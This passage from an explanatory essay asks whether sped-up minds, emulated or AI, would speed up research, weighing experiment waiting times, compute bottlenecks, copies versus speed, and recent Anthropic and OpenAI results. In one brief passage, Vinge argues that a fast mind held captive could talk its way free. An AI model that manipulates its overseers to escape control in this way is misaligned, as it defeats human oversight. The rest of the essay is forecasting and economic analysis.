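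This gives some support to both Kelly and *Think Twice*. Kelly wrote that people can run a simulation as fast as they like, but can test it only at the speed of the thing it imitates. *Think Twice* agrees that testing is necessary but argues that once researchers have verified part of a model, they can reuse it at millions of times real speed. In the formula, verification adds some rounds of experiments at the start and removes many later ones. A round lasts minutes for a drone, but to verify a model of human ageing directly, researchers would have to wait for people to age.

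A simulation must also run faster than the process it replaces, which is a serious obstacle to simulating living things. Simulations that follow every atom usually advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating one second of a molecule's motion therefore takes 500 trillion steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. At a million steps a second, the calculation would take almost 16 years.

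Researchers can avoid this where a simpler law describes the result. An astronomer can calculate a century of planetary motion in seconds without simulating atoms, and an engineer can design a bridge without simulating them either. *Think Twice* predicts that fast minds will discover thousands of such shortcuts by first studying detailed simulations. That could well happen in parts of chemistry. But the detailed simulations would run on computers that don't speed up with the emulation, so at k = 1,000 the 16 years of calculation would last 16,000 subjective years.

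### From mathematics to clinical trials

How much experiments hold back a faster mind varies greatly between fields. In the table below, every project needs two years of thinking at normal speed. The amounts of testing are round numbers chosen for illustration, but the length of a chemistry batch comes from the automated system that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe.

| Field | Tests that must follow one another | Total waiting | S at k = 1,000 | S at k = 1,000,000 |
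|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 proof checks of 1 minute | 1.7 hours | 910 | 10,400 |
| Software | 1,000 test runs of 10 minutes | 6.9 days | 96 | 106 |
| Chemistry | 50 batches of 4.5 hours | 9.4 days | 73 | 79 |
| Clinical trials | 3 trials of 1 year | 3 years | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Mathematics gains most because a proof needs no laboratory. Mathematicians used to rely on each other to check proofs, which could take months. Programs such as Lean can now check proofs written in a formal language, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that this has removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. Someone still has to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted and whether it matters, but an emulated mathematician could do that at full speed. Even in mathematics, 100 minutes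 of checking limit the overall gain at k = 1,000,000 to about one per cent of the speed-up in thinking.

In software, the wait depends on what the programmer needs to know. Checking whether a program gives the right output may take ten minutes, but finding out whether people like using it could take a month. One such month-long trial would reduce the speed-up at k = 1,000 from 96 to about 20.

Chemistry is just as sensitive to small delays. If the chemist had to wait a month for one ingredient, S would fall from 73 to 19. Such delays are common. A protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite took six months, including shipping. Its researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes laboratories where researchers can order experiments through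 software, which should remove some of the waiting between steps but would not speed up the reactions themselves.

Clinical trials gain least from fast thinking, but better drugs might shorten them considerably. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. He points out that the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. He thinks that if a fast mind designed equally effective drugs, a trial could take about a year, and many could run at once.

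A trial needs fewer patients when a treatment has a large effect, but it still has to wait for that effect to appear. A vaccine trial can produce results within months because people catch the disease within months. A trial would have to follow people for decades to show directly that a drug adds ten years to their lives. Amodei therefore thinks that research on ageing most needs a reliable early marker, such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is ageing. Researchers could use it to judge a drug within a year or two, but first they would have to establish that the marker predicts how long people live. Records and stored blood samples from people who have already died might provide some of that evidence without a new wait. Without them, an emulation at k = 1,000 could spend 30,000 subjective years waiting for a thirty-year study to end.

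## What do fast AI systems show about thinking speed and research?

AI models already write programs and mathematical proofs much faster than people do, so their record is a partial test of whether faster thinking makes research faster. They are not emulations, though. A model such as Anthropic's Claude has read far more than any researcher, makes mistakes that a researcher would not, and can run as hundreds of copies at once. We can learn from these models what happens to the rest of a project when the thinking takes much less time, but not how a greatly sped-up human mind would perform.

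The cleanest test would run one model at two speeds on the same tasks. Suppose an agent, a model that uses a computer's tools to complete tasks by itself, works on a program for an hour, producing text for 40 minutes and waiting 20 minutes for tests to run. Producing the text ten times faster would cut the hour to 24 minutes, making the whole task 2.5 times faster. AI companies' published figures are harder to interpret because they mostly compare a new model with an older one or with people, and the new model usually also makes better choices.

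### Work that a computer can check

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses AI to develop AI, describes an exercise the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

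The figure of 52 describes how fast the finished code runs, so it is neither a k nor a speed-up of research. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both started from the same kind of exercise. It shows how far a model can get when a computer scores every attempt and nobody has to decide whether the goal was right.

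Another of Anthropic's examples compares Claude's time with people's. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days of work, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times faster if a day means eight hours. This is a single success that the company chose to report, but Claude's time included waiting for real tests to run.

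Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours, so the agents spent about ten times as long on the problem. Working in parallel may have helped them as much as speed did. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

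The largest collection of results is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Nearly every result reportedly came from one agent answering one prompt. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claimed results include a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

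If these proofs are correct, the model has sometimes done in three hours what mathematicians had not managed in decades. Speed may not be the reason, because the model could have drawn on more of the literature than any specialist knows, or tried methods from a distant field. The three-hour figure also covers only the successes. OpenAI published about one group of results for every eleven problems it posed, so if the failures took as long, each group required more than 30 hours of computing.

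Outsiders can't yet test the claim about single agents. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Engadget also reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

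### Work that waits for people

The mathematical results also show that when thinking is fast, checking the work can take much longer than producing it. At three hours each, producing all 722 manuscripts one after another would take about 90 days, and with enough computers they could all be ready in three hours. If a specialist needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take about 60 years of work.

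The proof checker Lean can remove part of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, though a Lean version doesn't show whether a result is new. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These corrections were quick, but they show that it isn't safe to count a manuscript as a result on the day it appears.

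People still have to understand a proof after it is shown to be correct. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group called the release the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know. This need not take decades. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reports that the company's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, shared in May, had already led to further work. However, that was a single result, and mathematicians now have hundreds to understand.

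Programmers at Anthropic have run into a similar queue, because human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

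Part of the review can speed up too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website but missed the rest, so people still have good reason to review the changes. In computer security, Mythos Preview helped find more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and repairing them is now the slow step.

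People also still choose the direction of research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. The comparison favored the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human did badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. For now, a company that handed all its decisions to models to save time would probably make some of them worse.

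An emulated researcher would avoid some of these queues, because it would have the judgement of the person it came from and could choose its own direction and review its colleagues' code at full speed. It would still have to wait for human readers, for people to make changes in the outside world, and for computing power to run experiments. Forecasters disagree most about how much the wait for computing power matters.

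### Slow corporations

Most people find it hard to imagine a laboratory that thinks 50 times faster than any that exists. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining a slower one first. They describe three AI companies that each have 10 million H100-years of total computation for research. An H100-year is the computation one H100 GPU does in a year.

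| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers working over the same year at k = 50. SlowCorp is about as far below NormalCorp as AutomatedCorp is above it.

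Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if SlowCorp's disadvantages in speed, staff and talent make its progress ten times slower, AutomatedCorp's advantages in all three should make its progress at least ten times faster, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why thinking faster stops helping just above human speed.

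The guess of 20 is well below the 50-fold speedup, even though AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many staff and much better ones. On this estimate, the gain from speed alone must therefore be smaller than 20. The 50-fold speedup also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which an emulation that sleeps and takes weekends off would not get.

They considered several reasons why the two steps might differ. Adding workers helps less in a large team, so they cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raised AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. A week is also an awkwardly short time to get anything done, so they suggested giving SlowCorp two weeks.

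A harder objection is that an AI company might already have a sensible balance of researchers and chips, so losing researchers would hurt more than adding them would help. Similarly, a farmer who loses 99% of the water will lose most of the wheat, but one who gets 100 times as much water will hardly grow any more. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have kept finding uses for it. They doubt that the balance between researchers and chips has to stay within a narrow range to be useful.

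They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have as much computing power. To the aliens, a human laboratory would look much like AutomatedCorp, and a sceptic among them could say that its researchers would soon run short of chips. Human researchers are not helpless at our speed, so we should be careful about claiming that a shortage of chips would leave faster researchers helpless.

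This is a good argument against placing the limit at k = 1 without evidence, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above k = 50. Part of SlowCorp's loss would come from using methods suited to a different mix of people and chips. AutomatedCorp would have the same problem at first, so reversing the change wouldn't turn that part of the loss into a gain, though its researchers would have plenty of subjective time to develop new methods.

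The thought experiment also leaves out the time researchers would spend waiting for computations to finish. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore limits on how far a company can shorten a calculation by spreading it over more chips. In a real laboratory, a three-month training run would last 12.5 subjective years for researchers running at k = 50.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

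Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If they hardly change that ratio, because researchers and computing power are only useful together, σ is close to 0.

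A standard formula for the combined research effort Y from thinking L and computing power C, giving each equal weight, is

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let both inputs start at 1, then keep C fixed and multiply the thinking by k. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½ + ½/k)

which is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. If σ is larger, a researcher can save computing power by thinking harder, for example by designing better experiments or stopping bad ones early, and the gain grows.

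| σ | Research effort at k = 1,000 | Research effort at k = 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

A small change in σ near 1 matters more the faster the mind is. Raising σ from 0.83 to 1 multiplies the gain by about three at k = 1,000 and by more than 40 at k = 1,000,000.

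Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would let thinking replace chips without limit.

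They then assumed instead that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. As those runs grow, each experiment costs more, so experiments no longer become cheap as chip prices fall. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

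Data from the same companies therefore supported opposite answers, and there are too few data to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its value wrong would not affect the estimates, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts experiments at 90% of its research and development computing and final training runs at 10%.

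In an earlier exchange, the research group Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit the gain to about five times. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that the economic studies compare mixtures of labour and equipment that differ only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. The studies also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers think faster. Firms also substitute between labour and equipment more easily in the long run, once they have reorganised, and fast minds might reorganise in days.

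Davidson's most unusual argument is that enough minds could replace computers by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't think this is practical. Even at k = 1,000,000, matching one H100 would take 67 million emulations, each doing one multiplication per subjective second. The example shows only that a lack of computers isn't an absolute barrier to running such experiments.

He also argues, more practically, that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such. If they make an algorithm twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. He also finds it implausible that an unlimited number of extremely capable researchers would speed up AI progress less than tenfold. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that case, a shortage of computing power would hardly slow a rapid acceleration at first but could well limit it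 later.

### How large does an experiment have to be?

The efficiency argument works only if small experiments are informative. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or step-by-step reasoning with models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because such models are too weak to learn these skills. Even a carefully designed experiment on them would have shown nothing. More recently, the Claude agents' work on supervision succeeded at small scale but did not carry over cleanly.

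Davidson replies that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not. This counts strongly against a σ near zero. However, AI companies were training larger and larger models throughout, and may have learned things from them that many small experiments would not have shown.

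Greenblatt suggested in the comments that a company could get around the problem by aiming for a smaller final model, perhaps a thousand times smaller than the largest it could afford, and running many experiments close to that size. He estimated that using the smaller model would set the company back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Researchers who made years of progress in months could make up that loss.

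*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that makes this less certain. One study found that improved algorithms cut the computing needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 at small scales. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless the company also had more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and might find different ones if their supply of chips stopped growing.

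Whitfill and Wu now call their 2025 results inconclusive, and they and their co-authors propose measuring the overall effect of better AI on research instead. That effect matters for Bostrom's idea that a fast mind could go further by designing a better one. For this process to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each improvement in AI has to speed up the search for the next one by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding it.

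Cunningham and colleagues state the requirement in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests of AI models. They estimate that one more point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as the poll suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and comes from people using a different model, so the true gain per point could be lower. But the effect of each point also seems to be growing, so the next point may add more than this average.

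Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration closer to even. It occurs in 49% of his many simulations, which use different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Even if AI did its tasks a million times faster, people would still have to do the rest. If σ between tasks were 0.61, as he assumes, and AI could do unlimited work on half the tasks, research would speed up by at most 5.9 times. At 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

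An emulation of a good researcher should be able to do every mental task, so it would avoid that limit. A shortage of chips for experiments would still limit it. Tadepalli deliberately leaves this shortage out of his model, and including it would presumably lower his 49%. Faster thinking can also make the shortage worse, because AI researchers and emulations would both run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

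A direct experiment would help more than another model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and comparing what they achieve. Because this would be expensive with human teams, they propose using AI workers instead. Running the AI workers faster in some teams, while keeping their number and ability the same, would measure the effect of speed alone.

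## Does more thinking time lead to better ideas?

Faster thinking could raise the amount of research without making any of it better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog whose brain ran extremely fast would reach a single human insight in a thousand subjective years, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

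Even the weak kind seemed formidable to him. He argued that someone held captive by people who thought a million times more slowly would find a way to talk themselves free within a few years of their own time. Three of those years would take about 95 seconds outside. He also guessed that a mind running at that speed would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at k = 1,000,000 is more than 57,000 subjective years.

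### Dogs, people and libraries

In *Genius dogs*, a 1997 post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom asked whether a sped-up human or dog brain would be a superintelligence. Replying in *Re: Genius dogs*, Sandberg distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He said that speed adds only to the second, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Yudkowsky thought the answer was no if intelligence means smartness and yes if it means computing power.

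Bostrom's own half-joking suggestion relied on the argument that anyone with enough time can carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Trainers would teach twenty poodles the basic operations, upload the dogs, and take a majority vote at each step in case some got bored. The poodles could then run any program, including an emulation of a human genius. Hal Finney objected that the resulting intelligence would belong to the program, not the dogs.

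Unlike dogs, people build on their own results. A researcher can write down what a year's work established and start the next year from there. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that this kind of accumulation, which he calls cumulative culture, is central to our success as a species. A sped-up emulation of a trained physicist would start with knowledge built up over centuries by other people, and it could have a library as well. But culture accumulated because many people tried different things and copied what worked, so an emulation working alone would have to supply all the variety itself.

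Einstein's work on general relativity combined the two kinds of help. He spent about eight years on the theory, from 1907 to 1915, which would be about three days at k = 1,000. Partway through, he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who directed him to the geometry of curved spaces that the theory needed. Mathematicians had already published that geometry, so a sped-up Einstein with a library could probably have found it by himself, though it would have taken him some extra subjective months.

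Finney doubted that time could do the same for an average person, who he thought would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics however long they tried. He proposed giving an ordinary person some of the hardest puzzles from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, with no time limit. If the person's score stopped rising after a few hours, that would be some evidence of a ceiling, but weak evidence about research, because someone who first spent ten years studying mathematics might do much better. The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view, claiming that people can explain anything that can be explained, according to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. Even if he is right, finding an explanation might take longer than any realistic k would allow.

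### Practice without feedback

In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), the programmer Jeff Kaufman writes that thinking speed does not seem to be a major limit on coming up with good ideas. He gives no evidence and makes the claim mainly to explain why emulation had not impressed him as a teenager. Research on expertise gives his doubt some support.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by Kaj Sotala, reviews research on how practice builds skill. Practice improves a skill only if people find out how well each attempt went. Weather forecasters become very good at their work because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts learn much less from experience, since each question is different and they may never find out the answer. A 1992 comparison of professions grouped mathematicians,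 physicists and chess masters with weather forecasters, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and behavioural researchers with intelligence analysts.

A subjective century of mathematics should make an emulated mathematician better, because a proof either works or has a gap that someone can point to. A century spent thinking about the causes of wars might only make an emulated historian more confident, because adding speed doesn't help if the feedback has to come from the outside world.

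Good judgement can still get more out of the same information. Sotala describes a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts for events 300 days away were more accurate than other contestants' forecasts for events 100 days away. They listed what would have to happen for each outcome and weighed every item, which takes time that a fast mind would have. But the contest compared different people, so we can't use it to estimate how much an ordinary forecaster would gain from more time.

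### One fast mind or a hundred copies

A project that wants a hundred times as much thinking could run one emulation a hundred times faster, or run a hundred copies at normal speed. Economists have a standard formula for what the copies would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues begin from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which knowledge A grows at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that duplication hurts research more than manufacturing, because a factory that does the same work twice makes twice as many goods, while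 a second paper describing the same algorithm is almost worthless.

Speeding up one researcher leaves L unchanged and makes the same history happen sooner. If B(t) = A(kt), then

dB/dt = k × L^λ × B^(1 − β)

so progress rises by the full factor of k, as long as everything the researcher depends on speeds up too. With k copies instead, it rises by k^λ.

| Value of λ | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
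|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 16 times | 250 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.85 | 50 times | 355 times | 126,000 times |

Published estimates cover most of this range. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier studies and found an average λ of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labour, the relevant measure for copies. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) interprets the average as a sign that research is hard to divide among people working in parallel. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from individual studies, most between 0.1 and 0.5, though one study's range reaches 0.85.

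There is hardly any direct evidence about software research. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, sets λ at 0.4, although one of its calculations uses 0.14. It explains that the most reliable data can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, which is about 1.25 for software. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.32 fits that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.64. A hundred copies would make progress 6.3 times as fast in the first case and 40 times as fast in the second.

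Estimates from countries and industries also may not apply to copies of one person. When a field grows, some of the new researchers may be less able than the existing ones, and copying avoids that problem. Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new ones can start with the same knowledge and share their records. But copies would also share biases, and he suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

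He also doubts that the formula holds for very large numbers of researchers. It implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, install and test each improvement. He argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can work usefully at once. A single fast mind avoids part of this limit because it has nobody to coordinate with, but it still has to wait for the tests.

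Waiting for experiments can reverse the comparison. The measured values of λ come from real laboratories, so they already include the time experiments take, but the full factor of k does not. In the earlier ten-year project, where experiments took two years, a mind at k = 100 would finish 4.8 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, a hundred copies with a laboratory each would do ten times as much research as one copy. The fast mind could catch up by running many projects at once if it had as many laboratories as the copies.

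### Sharing one fast machine

Kaufman then argued that he had at first underestimated emulation, because the real gains come from saved copies. Operators could save a person at their creative best and run that copy for an hour on each new problem. If a line of thought depended on an uncertain claim, they could assure some copies that it was true and others that it was false, so that each could pursue one assumption without being distracted by doubt. They could also test teaching methods on two copies of the same person, which would remove the differences between people that make such trials noisy.

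Saved copies also mean that a fast machine can do the work of a slow team. At k = 100, it could run a hundred saved emulations in turn, giving each an hour of subjective time in every outside hour. They could be copies of one person or a hundred different people. The choice is then how to divide the machine's time. If N minds share it and λ is 0.5, total output is

(k/N) × N^0.5 = k/√N

One mind at k = 100 would do 100 times as much work as a single human researcher, while four minds would together do 50 times as much and a hundred would together do 10 times as much. Four different people would therefore be worth having only if their variety and criticism made the research at least twice as valuable. That much improvement seems likely in a project lasting several subjective centuries, where one person could spend most of the time on a mistake. One mind would be better for a calculation with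 a clear method.

By the earlier estimate, 20,000 of today's graphics processors could run one detailed emulation at about k = 5, and adding more would hardly make it faster. A project with a hundred times as many processors would therefore have to use them to run more emulations. At λ = 0.5, a hundred emulations at k = 5 would do about 50 times as much research as one human.

A group can do better than any of its members, within limits. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. They played far better than their strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He had been reading their online discussions, which makes his win less impressive. Thousands of copies of one average player would probably have done much worse, because the group included several young experts with different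 ideas.

### Growing old at high speed

At k = 1,000, a forty-year career takes about two weeks. Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that emulated minds would become less flexible with experience, much as large software systems become harder to change. They would eventually have to retire and be replaced by younger copies. If so, a mind run for a thousand subjective years would spend much of that time well past its peak.

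Studies of human scientists can't settle this, because their bodies age while they gain experience, but they suggest that experience is not simply harmful. The economist Benjamin Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their main discoveries about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. He attributes the change largely to longer training, because people had more to learn before they could contribute. A sped-up mind could complete extra training in little outside time.

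In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported in *Science* that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any one of the papers they publish. Famous work tends to come early because most scientists publish more when they are young. If each paper still had an equal chance of being the best over a career of centuries, an emulation's later papers would be as good as its early ones, but it would improve on its own best work less and less often. After n papers, the next would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best so far. A career of 100 papers would contain about five that were the best to date, counting the first, and a career of 10,000 would contain about ten.

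This calculation assumes that each paper has the same chance of success, regardless of the papers before it. Researchers should do better than it predicts if they build on their earlier results, and worse if they become less flexible. A few papers also receive far more citations than the rest, so one late paper could be cited more than all of a researcher's earlier work combined.

Restarting from a saved copy would restore a young mind without altering the brain, but the restarted researcher would have to learn what the old one had discovered. If each career lasted 40 subjective years, the first copy needed ten years to catch up, and each later copy needed one more year than the last, the thirty-first would spend its whole career studying. Better textbooks could delay that point. Several copies could also each learn a different part of the subject, but they would then need to coordinate.

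### Letting AI models think for longer

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, allow a more direct test because researchers can make the same model think for longer. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked examples. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many extensions could make the model repeat itself.

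Longer thinking can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues collected tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one task, models were told that a person had an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant statement about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant detail distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted it better but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract. But people with unlimited time can also talk themselves out of a correct answer.

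Giving a model many separate attempts at a problem is equivalent to running many copies of an emulation. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave one model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when only one of 250 attempts had to succeed. That is 3.5 times as many fixes for 250 times the work, which would give a λ of about 0.23. This is close to Sequeira and Neves's average, but probably by coincidence, since a score can't rise above 100%. Automatic tests identified the successful fixes. On problems without such a test, choosing among the answers by vote stopped improving the results after a few hundred attempts. An emulation project that ran hundreds of saved copies on one question would have the same difficulty recognising the best answer.

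Epoch AI's set of 68 Erdős problems, from September 2026, resembles research more than competition questions or software repairs do. Models solved two of the problems on a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. Further attempts therefore helped, but 63 problems remained unsolved. The result doesn't show how one much longer attempt would compare with many short ones.

A model's long attempt at a problem also differs from a long human career because the model's connections stay fixed while it works. The model can use what it has written so far, but it does not acquire new skills as a mathematician does over several years. An emulation whose connections can change could spend a subjective decade learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and then return to the problem.

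## Would different parts of thought need different speed-ups?

Speeding up a whole brain by a single factor doesn't change how well the person thinks. A more ambitious idea is to speed up each part of thought by a different factor, so that reasoning runs thousands of times faster while perception or forgetting stays closer to its old pace. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for such a differential speed-up. It comes up mostly in passing remarks in online discussions of brain emulation, so the case below is reconstructed from those remarks and from what neuroscientists know about timing in the brain.

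### From milliseconds to weeks

The brain's processes run at very different speeds, and a uniform speed-up shortens all of them by the same factor.

| Process | Ordinary time | Outside time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Microseconds |
| Synapses tire or strengthen briefly | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Tenths of a millisecond to milliseconds |
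| Synapses change strength lastingly | Minutes to hours | About 0.1 seconds to several seconds |
| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | A minute and a half to half an hour |

Neuroscientists have spent decades testing equations for the fastest of these processes. They know much less about the slow ones, which depend on more of the cell's machinery, including the machinery that makes new proteins.

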